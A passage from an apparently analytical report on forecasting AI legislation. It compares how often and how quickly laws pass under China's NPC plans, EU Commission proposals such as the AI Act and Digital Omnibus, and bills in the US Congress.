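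NPC Observer gives only average passage rates for the 12th and 13th NPCs combined, about 75 percent for Category I and 25 percent for Category II. The 12th-term figures in the table are derived from those averages, so they are approximate.

| Term | Category I projects reviewed | Category II projects reviewed | Major bills considered from outside the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th (2013–2018) | About 75% | About 20% | 6 |
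| 13th (2018–2023) | 52 of 69 (75%) | 14 of 47 (30%) | 3 by 2020 |
| 14th (2023–2028) | Term still running | Term still running | Term still running |

When the 14th plan came out, NPC Observer expected similar results. The final rate will not be known until the term ends in 2028, and a count made now would have the problem of unfinished cases described above.

Most unfinished projects reappear in the next plan. Of the 33 Category II projects left over in 2023, 17 moved up to Category I, and 13 of those already had a published draft. Seven of the 50 unfinished projects were left out of the new plan, but some of them still went ahead. Legislators adopted a law on Antarctic activities on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported, and a revision of the Urban Real Estate Administration Law is on the 2026 list for a first review.

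High-level support does not guarantee progress either. The Party's Central Committee called for a law to promote cultural industries in 2014, and the government released two drafts in 2019. The law was a Category I project in the 13th plan but only Category II in the 14th. In 2025 the State Council still listed it among bills in preparation.

Bills from outside the plans used to be common. The 9th, 10th and 11th Standing Committees, which sat from 1998 to 2013, each considered at least 20 major bills that their five-year plans had not listed, according to NPC Observer. Unlisted bills are now the exception because the plans have become longer and the legislature follows them more closely. The general paragraph at the end of Category I still allows some. The 13th NPC passed a fair number of bills on defence and national security under similar wording in the previous plan.

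### Annual plans compared with results

A five-year plan gives little indication of when a law will pass, so the annual plans are more useful for short forecasts. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) listed 14 bills for continued review and 23 for a first review. Comparing it with the 2026 plan shows what happened to all 37 bills.

| List in the 2025 plan | Bills | Enacted in 2025 | Read but not enacted | Not read |
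|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued review | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| First review: new laws | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| First review: revisions of existing laws | 15 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 37 | 20 | 11 | 6 |

The total of 20 enacted bills matches the Standing Committee's work report, which counted six new laws and 14 revised ones, according to CGTN (2026). An independent count in *Year in Review* (Changhao, 2025) has 13 major revisions instead of 14, a difference too small to matter here.

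Of the bills in the annual plan that had already had a first reading, 93 percent passed within the year, compared with 30 percent of those still waiting for one. The bills that passed from the second group were all revisions. None of the eight new laws in that group passed in 2025, but at least four had passed by 6 November 2026: the environmental code, the law on development planning and the ethnic unity law in March, and the law on public-interest litigation by prosecutors in November. An AI law would also be a new law, so the overall rate of 20 in 37 would overstate its chance of passing in its first year on the schedule.

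Even a named bill can move backwards. A revision of the State Compensation Law was on the first-review list in 2025, but the NPC Standing Committee moved it back to the preparatory projects in 2026.

The preparatory list is the most relevant one for AI because AI legislation has been on it. In 2025 the list named 22 main projects. A year later, half had moved up (four had had a first reading and seven were scheduled for one), ten were still preparatory, and one was no longer listed. Two of the 22, the Antarctic law and a revision of the Water Law, were adopted on 6 November 2026, about 18 months after the 2025 plan came out. Others on the list may have passed at sessions earlier that year.

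The 2026 plan has 34 bills, and the year's legislative work is not over. Three had already passed when the plan came out, and four more passed in November. Some bills were still moving slowly in August. Xinhua reported that legislators were reviewing the draft healthcare security law and the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that month, for example. The State Council had planned to submit both in 2025.

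### How a pass rate of 19 percent can look like 75

*China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), published in June by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, gives a much more favourable count. It reports that only four of the 16 draft laws in the previous year's plan were still pending and had been carried into the new one. It describes the other 12 as "enacted or otherwise completed", so the share enacted within about a year may be lower than 75 percent.

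The review attributed the 16 drafts to the Standing Committee's plan, but that plan had 37 bills. The 16 match the drafts that the State Council intended to submit to the Standing Committee, which are listed in *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, an annex to the State Council's plan that names the agency drafting each bill. The State Council's work on a bill is largely finished once it submits the draft, so the bill can be missing from its next plan while the legislature is still considering it.

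For example, China IP Law Update noted that a revision of the Trademark Law was missing from the State Council's 2026 plan, then added a correction that it was in the Standing Committee's plan. The revision had moved from one plan to the other without being passed.

Checking the 16 drafts against the Standing Committee's 2026 plan, as revised on 20 April, gives a very different result:

| Status in April 2026 | Draft laws | Share of the 16 |
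|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 3 | 19% |
| Pending after a first reading | 6 | 38% |
| Waiting for a first reading | 7 | 44% |

The three enacted laws were the law on development planning and the revisions of the Foreign Trade Law and the Food Safety Law. The State Council had submitted nine of the 16 planned bills to the legislature, or 56 percent. ADVANT Nctm was writing seven weeks later, and some of the six pending bills could have passed by then. But even if all six had, the pass rate would have been 56 percent, not 75 percent.

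"Completed" has a different meaning for each body, so it is easy to mistake a completed bill for an enacted one. For a ministry, it can mean sending a draft to the State Council, and for the State Council, sending it to the legislature. In NPC Observer's tallies, it means that the legislature has reviewed the bill. Only enactment settles a forecast about a law, so forecasters should look for an adoption date rather than infer adoption from a bill's absence from a later plan.

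### Technology laws from listing to passage

Technology laws have followed much the same pattern as other planned laws. The table covers five well-known ones that passed and one that has not. The first listing is the law's earliest appearance in a five-year plan, except for the Cybersecurity Law, where it is the year drafting began. The Telecommunications Law may have been listed earlier than the table shows.

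| Law | First listing | First reading | Passage | Listing to first reading | First reading to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Monopoly | 1993–94 | June 2006 | August 2007 | More than 12 years | 14 months |
| E-Commerce | October 2013 | December 2016 | August 2018 | 38 months | 20 months |
| Cybersecurity | 2014 | June 2015 | November 2016 | About 1 year | 16 months |
| Data Security | September 2018 | June 2020 | June 2021 | 22 months | 11 months |
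| Personal Information Protection | September 2018 | October 2020 | August 2021 | 25 months | 10 months |
| Telecommunications | 2003 or earlier | None | None | More than 22 years so far | Not started |

The time before the first reading ranges from about one year to more than 22 years. All five of the enacted laws passed within 20 months of their first reading, with a median of 14 months. Most of the uncertainty about when a Chinese technology law will pass therefore comes from not knowing when the bill will reach the legislature. A bill that took the median time would need its first reading by about October 2027 to pass by the end of 2028.

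The Anti-Monopoly Law fits Truex's explanation well. Three agencies, responsible for commerce, planning and business registration, each wanted to enforce it. This was the main dispute, and the law passed after more than a decade without resolving it. The government then divided enforcement among all three agencies until it merged their antitrust offices in 2018.

Ministry officials began drafting the Telecommunications Law in 1980, and it has been neither enacted nor dropped. The State Council issued telecommunications regulations in 2000, which have governed the industry since and made a statute less urgent. The law is a Category II project in the current five-year plan, and the NPC Standing Committee listed it as preparatory again in 2026.

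These six laws are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give a reliable pass rate. The table is better evidence of which stages take the most time, and bills in other fields show the same pattern. The Private Economy Promotion Law passed on 30 April 2025 after three reviews in quick succession, and the legislature skipped the usual public comment on the second draft, according to Changhao. The environmental code took about 11 months from its first review to passage, although it combines ten existing laws and parts of some two dozen others.

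One exception is the draft Financial Stability Law, which had its first reading in December 2022. The 2025 plan scheduled it for further review in August 2025, but it was still pending when the 2026 plan came out. The law deals with who pays when a bank fails, which affects the central bank, the regulators and local governments. The months listed in the plans are for a law's next review, not its passage. For example, the revised Arbitration Law was due for review in April 2025 and passed on 12 September (NPC Observer, *Chinese Legislature Revokes Landmark 1985 Delegation of Economic Lawmaking Power*, 2026).

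### The AI law in successive plans

AI first appeared in a five-year plan in 2018, as a research topic in Category III. In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. That September the Standing Committee moved AI from Category III to the general paragraph at the end of Category I, with the wording "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". NPC Observer took this to mean that AI legislation would have the same priority as other Category I projects, but not that the legislature would definitely consider a bill.

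The State Council listed the draft AI law again in 2024, but not in 2025. The annex to the 2025 plan lists 16 drafts for submission and 25 more in preparation, including the Telecommunications Law, but no AI law. In the plan itself, the State Council promised only to advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI, which it could do through several narrower laws or amendments instead of a single AI law.

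In its more ambitious 2026 plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in ADVANT Nctm's translation. The word "comprehensive" suggests that the government again had a single broad statute in mind. The State Council also promised faster legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The plan listed a cybercrime law among the bills in preparation, but still no AI law.

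The Standing Committee, which schedules bills, did not change its wording on AI between 2025 and 2026. Both annual plans put "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" at the end of the preparatory list, among subjects on which the responsible bodies should do research and drafting. The legislature would then schedule a review "as circumstances permit". The stronger language in 2026 came from the State Council.

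Another subject in that group has advanced further. The Standing Committee described the subject as unlawful conduct online in 2025 and narrowed it to online abuse in 2026. On 29 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft law on cyberbullying that also covers abuse using AI, as AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reported. The government has not published a draft of a general AI law.

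Officials have continued to promise an AI law. On 31 July Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up the law and try to offer a distinctively Chinese approach to governing AI, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Caixin reported that his colleague Wang Ruomeng, in the November statement, described such a law as the framework for a system of AI laws and regulations. Neither official gave a date for a draft. On 6 November the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but this treaty puts no general duties on Chinese developers.

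By December 2026, about 42 months had passed since the State Council first listed a draft AI law, longer than the E-Commerce, Data Security and Personal Information Protection laws each took to reach a first reading. This could mean that a bill is due soon, or that the AI law resembles the Telecommunications Law more than the other three. The government has made some form of this promise every year since 2023, so the promises do little to show which is true. A published draft, a named drafting agency or a place on the Standing Committee's first-review list would be much stronger evidence.

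One reason for the delay is disagreement about what the law should do. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the newspaper Global Times (环球时报, 2026) in March that AI legislation was difficult worldwide and had to balance regulation with support for the industry.

### Why ministry rules come first

China has regulated AI since 2022, mostly through rules issued by ministries and other agencies. Agencies can make such rules quickly. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI services, such as chatbots, in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It revised the text substantially, partly to exempt systems not offered to the public, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The State Council first listed an AI law during the same months, and that law still has no public draft.

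Other AI rules took longer, but none took as long as the technology laws above. The rules on recommendation algorithms went from a public draft in August 2021 to taking effect in March 2022. Those on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, went from a draft in January 2022 to taking effect in January 2023, and those on labelling AI-generated content went from a draft in September 2024 to taking effect in September 2025.

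The procedure explains much of the difference. An agency's leaders can approve a rule at their own meeting, and its head then signs it. The rule needs no readings in the legislature and doesn't compete for a place on its schedule. Several agencies may still have to agree, as with the generative AI rules, which seven agencies issued together, but each can keep its existing powers. A comprehensive statute would have to divide responsibility among them for years, which gives them more reason to resist.

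Under the Legislation Law, agency rules cannot impose new duties on citizens or companies without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation or order. Agencies can set only minor penalties through their own rules. The generative AI rules therefore rely on the Cybersecurity, Data Security and Personal Information Protection laws for much of their force. Agencies could write rules quickly in 2023 partly because the legislature had spent the previous decade passing those slower laws.

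Many Chinese experts see this order as deliberate. In an interview with *Legal Daily* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described a policy of regulating particular uses of AI first and writing a unified law when conditions are right. He argued that AI is used in such varied ways that an early general law might contain little beyond vague principles. Court cases and local experiments could meanwhile show what works. NPC Observer similarly notes that Chinese statutes usually codify reforms the government has already tested.

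Rules can therefore make an AI law more or less likely. They give drafters tested provisions to copy, which should make a bill easier to write. But they also deal with the most urgent problems, so the government can delay a law, as it has with telecommunications. A narrow amendment can also make delay easier. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, less than two months after the amendment's first reading. The article supports AI research and calls for ethical standards and better risk monitoring, but it is not a comprehensive law.

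Zhi also suggested priorities for the next three to five years, including clarifying the rules on training data and legal liability, and moving requirements such as algorithm registration and safety assessments from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. The government could do all of this through a single AI statute or through amendments and State Council regulations. Only a statute would count toward a forecast of a Chinese AI law, even if the other measures put the same duties on developers.

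## The European Union: how long Commission proposals take

Most Commission proposals eventually become law, so an EU forecast usually depends more on when a law will pass than on whether it passes. Major digital laws have mostly taken two to four years from proposal to signature, longer than the average for EU legislation. These times start from a complete text, unlike the Chinese times, which start from first listing.

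### The share of proposals that pass

The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the term from July 2019 to July 2024. Parliament handled 598 proposals under this procedure, including 468 that the Commission submitted during the term and 130 left over from before the 2019 election. By the end of the term, Parliament and the Council had signed 415 and the Commission had withdrawn 43. About 120 were unfinished.

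Of the 598 files handled, 415 (69 percent) became law within the term. Those 415 were 91 percent of the 458 files that were either signed or withdrawn.

The signed, withdrawn and unfinished files add up to about 579, which is 19 fewer than the number of new proposals. The number of new proposals comes from the Commission's register and the other figures from Parliament, so different cut-off dates may explain part of the gap. The gap makes little difference here, because even if all 19 missing files had become law, the first rate would be 73 percent instead of 69.

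The 85 to 90 percent in the long-run data of Bressanelli and colleagues is a better estimate of an ordinary proposal's chance of eventually passing than either 69 or 91 percent. The 69 percent is too low because many of the unfinished files were recent. The Commission tabled 150 of its 468 proposals after the start of 2023, less than 19 months before the term ended. The 91 percent is probably too high because it leaves out the unfinished files.

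Failures also tend to be recorded late. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of the European Parliament under the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2019) reports that, of the proposals from the 2004–2009 term, Parliament's database listed 26 as lapsed or withdrawn when checked in 2014 and 56 when checked in 2019. With 454 files concluded in that term, the later count lowers the pass rate from about 95 to 89 percent. Three older proposals, from 2000 and 2003, were still officially open in 2014 as what officials called "sleeping beauties", but had lapsed or been withdrawn by 2019.

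Elections end few proposals directly. After the 2019 election, the leaders of Parliament's political groups chose to continue with 120 of the 130 proposals they inherited and asked the Commission to withdraw the other ten. Parliament rejected even fewer, voting down only two proposals in plenary during the whole term. Most proposals that fail are therefore withdrawn, which is the Commission's decision. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may withdraw a proposal at any time before the Council has acted, but must justify doing so and cannot use withdrawal as a veto.

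### Why the average duration is too short for a comprehensive law

Parliament measures duration from the Commission's proposal to the signature of the final act.

| Files signed in the 2019–2024 term | Average duration in months |
|---|---|
| All files | 20 |
| All files except urgent ones | 24 |
| Concluded at first reading | 17 |
| Concluded at first reading, except urgent ones | 20 |
| Concluded at early second reading | 39 |
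| Urgent files | 1.7 |

In an early second-reading agreement, negotiators reach a deal after Parliament has voted on its first-reading position but before the Council adopts its own. The 39-month average for these agreements is a poor measure of how long difficult laws take, because nearly all of the files were spending programmes for the 2021–2027 budget. The Commission proposed them in 2018, and an election, a change of Commission and the pandemic delayed them. The AI Act finished at first reading and still took 38 months, more than twice the first-reading average.

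Routine and urgent files lower the averages. Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 files, mostly temporary measures on Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Another 20 went through a simplified procedure, which lets a committee approve a proposal with little or no amendment. One of these, a decision on the Commission's vote for a capital increase at the European Investment Fund, took just over a month in late 2020. Other files only codified existing law.

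Excluding urgent files raises the overall average from 20 to 24 months, but the 24-month average still includes many easy files. A stricter calculation would exclude all 118 files that needed no trilogue. Parliament does not give their average duration, but if it was six months, the other 297 files would have taken about 26 months on average.

Routine files were also common in earlier terms. Of the 447 files concluded between 2004 and 2009, 106 were uncontroversial codifications, repeals or technical adjustments. Files concluded at first reading in that term took 15 months on average, with a range of 1.8 to 47.9 months.

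Averages taken partway through a term can be even more misleading. At the end of 2021, the European Parliament reported an average of 12 months for first-reading files, which it attributed partly to the unusual number of urgent and simplified procedures. The average was probably also low because slower proposals from the new Commission were still pending. Together, the two reports imply that first-reading files signed after 2021 took about 20 months on average.

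### Ten major digital proposals

The table covers ten well-known proposals, including two that failed and one that is still pending. The third column shows how many months the Council took to agree on its position for negotiations with Parliament. All durations are rounded, and the last date is 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Proposed | Months to Council position | Outcome | Months to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
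| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 January 2012 | 41 | Signed 27 April 2016 | 51 |
| Copyright Directive | 14 September 2016 | 20 | Signed 17 April 2019 | 31 |
| ePrivacy Regulation | 10 January 2017 | 49 | Dropped 11 February 2025 | 97 |
| Digital Markets Act | 15 December 2020 | 11 | Signed 14 September 2022 | 21 |
| Digital Services Act | 15 December 2020 | 11 | Signed 19 October 2022 | 22 |
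| AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 19 | Signed 13 June 2024 | 38 |
| Data Act | 23 February 2022 | 13 | Signed 13 December 2023 | 22 |
| Child sexual abuse regulation | 11 May 2022 | 42 | Pending | 55 so far |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 15 September 2022 | 10 | Signed 23 October 2024 | 25 |
| AI Liability Directive | 28 September 2022 | None | Dropped 11 February 2025 | 28 |

All seven signed laws remain in force, although the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to EUR-Lex. For the two failed proposals, the outcome date is the day the Commission announced in its work programme that it intended to withdraw them. It formally withdrew them later that year.

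The seven enacted laws took a median of 25 months and an average of 30, a quarter longer than the 24 months for all non-urgent files. The cumulative incidence also includes the three proposals that have not passed.

| Months after proposal | Enacted | Dropped | Unresolved | Cumulative incidence of enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30% |
| 36 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 48 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
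| 54 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% |

The only pending proposal is already older than any of the enacted laws was when signed, so up to month 54 the cumulative incidence is the number enacted divided by ten. It reaches 50 percent at month 31, six months later than the median for the enacted laws alone.

With Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of enactment within 36 months is still 50 percent, but with only ten cases, the 90 percent interval runs from about 27 to 73 percent. This interval is too narrow because it treats the cases as independent, while the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act were a package and moved through the institutions almost together.

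The choice of cases also affects the estimate, since the list consists of prominent proposals and a proposal can become prominent by being contested. Four other digital laws from the same years passed within three years: the Data Governance Act (18 months), the European Media Freedom Act (19), the revised cybersecurity directive known as NIS2 (24) and the revised digital identity regulation (34). Adding them raises the share enacted within 36 months from 50 to 64 percent, but the higher figure is biased upward because these four come from a list of enacted laws. Without a full count of digital proposals, a reasonable estimate is that a new comprehensive one has a 50 to 65 percent chance of being enacted within three years.

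Readers can also use the table to update a forecast once a proposal is under way. Seven of the ten proposals were unresolved after 24 months, and three of those seven passed by month 48. This gives a proposal still unresolved after two years a roughly 43 percent chance of passing in the next two, but the estimate is rough because it rests on only seven cases.

### The Council's position as an early signal

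Most of the difference between fast and slow laws came before the Council agreed its position. The Council took 10 to 13 months for the four fastest laws, about 20 for the Copyright Directive and the AI Act, and 41 for the GDPR. All seven were signed 9 to 18 months after that, with a median of 11. The GDPR took more than twice as long as the Digital Services Act overall, but both took about the same time after the Council agreed its position.

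China's technology laws followed a similar pattern, with most of the delay coming before the first reading. In both systems, the slow part is getting agreement among bodies that can each hold up the text, which are ministries in China and national governments in the EU. The EU process is easier to follow because the Council publishes its position.

A Council position does not guarantee a law. Governments agreed a position on the ePrivacy Regulation in February 2021, after four years, but the negotiations with Parliament failed. Counting the child sexual abuse regulation, nine of the ten proposals reached a Council position, and seven of those nine have passed.

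A provisional deal between the negotiators is much stronger evidence, although governments sometimes reject one. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a directive for people who work through digital platforms such as delivery apps, but the deal failed to get a qualified majority in the Council. A second deal in February 2024 succeeded. Parliament called several such cases late in the term a worrying development and detailed five files that were eventually adopted after further negotiation. Those five were only about 2 percent of the roughly 300 files that went through trilogues and were signed that term.

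In the same period, one proposal failed twice at this stage. Governments rejected provisional deals on coordinating social security benefits in 2019 and 2021, and the proposal, made in 2016, was still pending when a new Parliament took office in 2024. After a provisional deal, a forecaster can reasonably put the chance of enactment above 95 percent, but should allow several months for legal editing, votes and signature.

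### How the failed and pending proposals stalled

The ePrivacy Regulation would have replaced a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications, which includes rules on cookies and tracking. Parliament had its negotiating position by October 2017, nine months after the proposal. The Council agreed on its own position 40 months later. When the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, it expected no agreement and thought newer laws had made the text outdated. The old directive remained in force throughout, so governments that disliked the proposal lost little by waiting.

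In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and a revised Product Liability Directive on the same day. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, for example by requiring companies to disclose evidence and by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Council never agreed a position on it. The revised Product Liability Directive, which made producers liable for defective software, including AI, was signed after 25 months. It covered part of the same problem, which weakened the case for a second law, and the Commission listed the AI directive for withdrawal less than four months later.

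The child sexual abuse regulation is the hardest of the ten to classify. It has strong political support in principle, but governments and Parliament disagree about when authorities may require or allow services to scan private messages. The sixth trilogue ended in September without agreement on this point, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026), published by the German digital-rights site Netzpolitik. Rudl's November article, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), reported that Parliament insists that surveillance should be targeted and require a judge's permission, which the Commission and the Council oppose. It also described talk of going around Parliament's negotiating team.

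The negotiators planned to finish by 8 December 2026. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that they had still not settled important points on 2 December. Even if they meet the target, the final votes and signature would probably take another two to six months. The process would then have taken 57 to 61 months, longer than any enacted law in the table.

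Delay has done less harm in this case because a temporary law prevents an immediate legal gap while negotiators work on the permanent one. It lets services scan messages voluntarily, as an exception to EU privacy rules, and the EU has extended it until 2028, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) and CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported. Its next expiry date could put pressure on negotiators again, but they can also ask for another extension.

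In all three cases, an older law, a parallel proposal or a temporary rule already covered part of the subject. The GDPR passed even though it also had a predecessor, so an existing rule does not by itself mean a proposal will fail. But it makes a long delay easier to tolerate, as telecommunications regulations have in China.

### What studies of duration found

Political scientists who study EU decision speed have concentrated on voting rules, Parliament's powers and, more recently, the complexity of proposals.

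Schulz and König found that qualified majority voting shortened the time to a decision, while Parliament's involvement lengthened it. Under unanimity, one reluctant government can delay a law until the others meet its demands, but under majority voting the others can outvote it.

Golub's criticism of this research makes the size of these effects uncertain. One problem is that standard models assume a factor changes a proposal's pace by the same proportion however long the proposal has been pending. Majority voting might help an easy proposal pass in its first months but do much less for one still contested after three years. A single multiplier, such as the near-fourfold delay that Schulz and König attributed to Parliament, would then be wrong for most of the time a proposal is pending.

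These findings help to explain why EU laws take longer now than in the 1980s, but they do little to explain the differences among recent digital laws. All ten proposals in the table went through the same procedure, with qualified majority voting in the Council and equal powers for Parliament, yet the Digital Markets Act took 21 months and the GDPR took 51.

Current proposals vary in complexity. Hurka and Haag linked complexity to the length of negotiations, and treated it as several properties, including a text's structure, its language and its connections to other laws. Complex subjects can also involve more of Parliament's committees. For the AI Act, two committees led the work and more than four others gave opinions.

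Among the ten proposals, length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The GDPR has 99 articles and the Digital Services Act has 93, but the GDPR took more than twice as long. The two proposals that failed were short, with 29 articles for ePrivacy and nine for AI liability. Forecasters would probably learn more from whether governments disagree about the law's purpose or only about its details. Early Council meetings often give some indication of this, well before the Council adopts a formal position.

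Article 122 of the EU treaty allows the Council to act on a Commission proposal without Parliament during severe economic difficulties. The Commission used it 14 times from 2020 to 2023, compared with five times in the previous decade. It would not suit a comprehensive AI law, because measures under it must be temporary, targeted and economic.

### The Digital Omnibus and the postponed AI Act duties

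The EU's fastest recent AI law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was an amendment that postponed parts of an earlier law. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, though a list published by the Council gives 17 November.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 19 November 2025 |
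| Parliament's amendments | 26 March 2026 |
| Provisional deal | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's approval | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's approval | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 8 July 2026 |
| Publication | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 |

The process took 231 days from proposal to signature, or less than eight months. The AI Act itself took five times as long. Parliament's final position replaced its March amendments and matched the text agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). Parliament adopted this position by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

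The amendment moved quickly mainly because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. If it had arrived later, companies would have had to comply with rules that the EU was about to postpone. The Council of the EU said in its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, that negotiators had treated this part of a larger digital package with "utmost priority". The amendment entered into force six days before the deadline.

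*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), as the Omnibus is officially called, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for high-risk systems in listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Those for AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

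The Commission originally proposed tying these dates to the availability of standards. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary support was ready, with final deadlines in case it never did. Parliament and the Council removed the conditional start and kept the final deadlines as fixed dates, which made the schedule more predictable but ruled out an earlier start.

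The amendment also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe linked the ban on sexual images to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market by August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial.

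The postponement applied to high-risk systems but not to the AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the duties on frontier developers. Those duties have applied since August 2025. A headline about a delay to "the AI Act" could therefore mislead a forecaster about frontier AI law.

The Omnibus does not belong in the table of ten because it changed selected parts of an existing law and had a fixed deadline. Including it would suggest that new comprehensive laws pass faster than the evidence supports. It is a much better precedent for predicting whether the EU will amend the AI Act again before a set of duties takes effect, particularly if governments and industry both want more time.

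The AI Act was signed 38 months after its proposal, but its main high-risk duties will start 79 months after the proposal at the earliest. At signature, those duties were due to start about 26 months later, and the amendment extended that gap to 42 months. A forecast of when EU rules will bind companies therefore needs a separate estimate of the time between enactment and application, including the chance that the EU changes the date again.

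## The US Congress: from introduced bills to agenda items

The share of US proposals that become law ranges from about 1 to 50 percent, depending on which proposals are counted. Every two years, members of Congress introduce thousands of bills, most of which are not expected to pass, while party leaders announce only a dozen or two priorities. A forecast for an AI law should start from the record of proposals with similar backing.

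### Introduced bills

By 2 December 2026, members of the 119th Congress had introduced 17,500 bills and passed 149 laws, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). Just under 0.9 percent of the bills had become law, and 87 percent had never left committee.

| Congress | Introduced | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–2017) | 12,063 | 329 | 2.7% |
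| 115th (2017–2019) | 13,556 | 443 | 3.3% |
| 116th (2019–2021) | 16,601 | 344 | 2.1% |
| 118th (2023–2025) | 19,316 | 274 | 1.4% |
| 119th, to 2 December 2026 | 17,500 | 149 | 0.9% |

The shares are rough because the sources define the totals differently. Politico Pro's figures for the first three Congresses include resolutions, many of which cannot become law. For the 118th, the number of laws comes from Legis1, a legislative news site, and the number of bills from Rogers (2025), who wrote for the tracking service BillTrack50. Rogers also reported that 636 bills had "passed", a success rate of 3.3 percent. Only 274 became law, so the 636 probably includes measures that passed just one chamber. Reading "passed" as "enacted" would give a rate more than twice the true one.

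The figure for the 119th Congress will also rise. The 118th had enacted 137 laws by the same point in its term and finished with 274, so half of its laws came in the last few weeks. The 119th has also sped up. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws in mid-October. *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (Incumbent, 2026) shows that President Trump signed Public Law 119-155 on 3 December, and because public laws are numbered in sequence, the total by then was about 155. If the 119th also doubled its total in the final weeks, it would finish with about 300 laws, or 1.7 percent of the bills introduced so far.

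Even a final pass rate would be a poor base rate for an AI law, partly because introducing a bill takes a member very little effort. Senators introduced 3,038 bills in 2013–2014 and 5,428 (about 54 per senator) in 2021–2022, according to a table from Brookings (2024). Extra bills lower the pass rate even if Congress enacts as many laws as before. The laws that pass also include many minor ones, such as those that name post offices, so the rate is weak evidence that major legislation is either likely or unlikely to pass.

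Duplicate bills lower the pass rate further. Sponsors often introduce the same text in both chambers as companion bills, although only one of the two can become law. If they do this in three successive Congresses and the House version becomes law in the third, the records show six bills and one law, a pass rate of 17 percent, for a single proposal that succeeded. If party leaders instead copy the text into a spending law in the third Congress, the records show six failed bills even though the text was enacted.

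### Bills that leave committee or pass one chamber

A bill's prospects improve greatly once it leaves committee. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) tracked about 550 Senate bills per Congress that a committee had approved or that had reached the floor without committee approval, along with the more than 700 House bills per Congress that reached the Senate. They recorded whether each bill became law on its own or had its text inserted into another law.

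| Starting point and outcome | 115th | 116th | 117th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill past committee: became its own law | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Senate bill past committee: own law or inside another | 31% | 31% | 47% |
| Bill passed by the Senate: became its own law | 55% | 46% | 64% |
| Bill passed by the House: became its own law | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Bill passed by the House: own law or inside another | 35% | 36% | 40% |

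The row for bills passed by the Senate is calculated from Volden and Wiseman's other percentages. In the 115th Congress, for example, 24 percent of the Senate bills that got past committee became laws of their own, and another 20 percent passed the Senate but went no further, so 24 of every 44 bills that passed the Senate became law.

Senate approval is stronger evidence than House approval. A House majority can pass a bill that the other party opposes, but most Senate bills need either 60 votes or the consent of every senator, so a bill that passes there usually has support from both parties. More than half of the House bills that reached the Senate got no action there, not even a hearing. The few that got through a Senate committee nearly always became law in some form.

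Party control also affected whether bills advanced. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency during the 115th Congress, and Democrats did during the 117th. In the 116th, when control was divided, Senate-passed bills became law less often and more House bills died without Senate action.

These rates are useful for updating a forecast when a bill moves, but they do not mean that a committee vote itself improves a weak bill's chances. Committees tend to approve bills that already have support, so a forecaster who knew about that support beforehand should raise the probability by less than the table suggests.

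### Text that becomes law inside another bill

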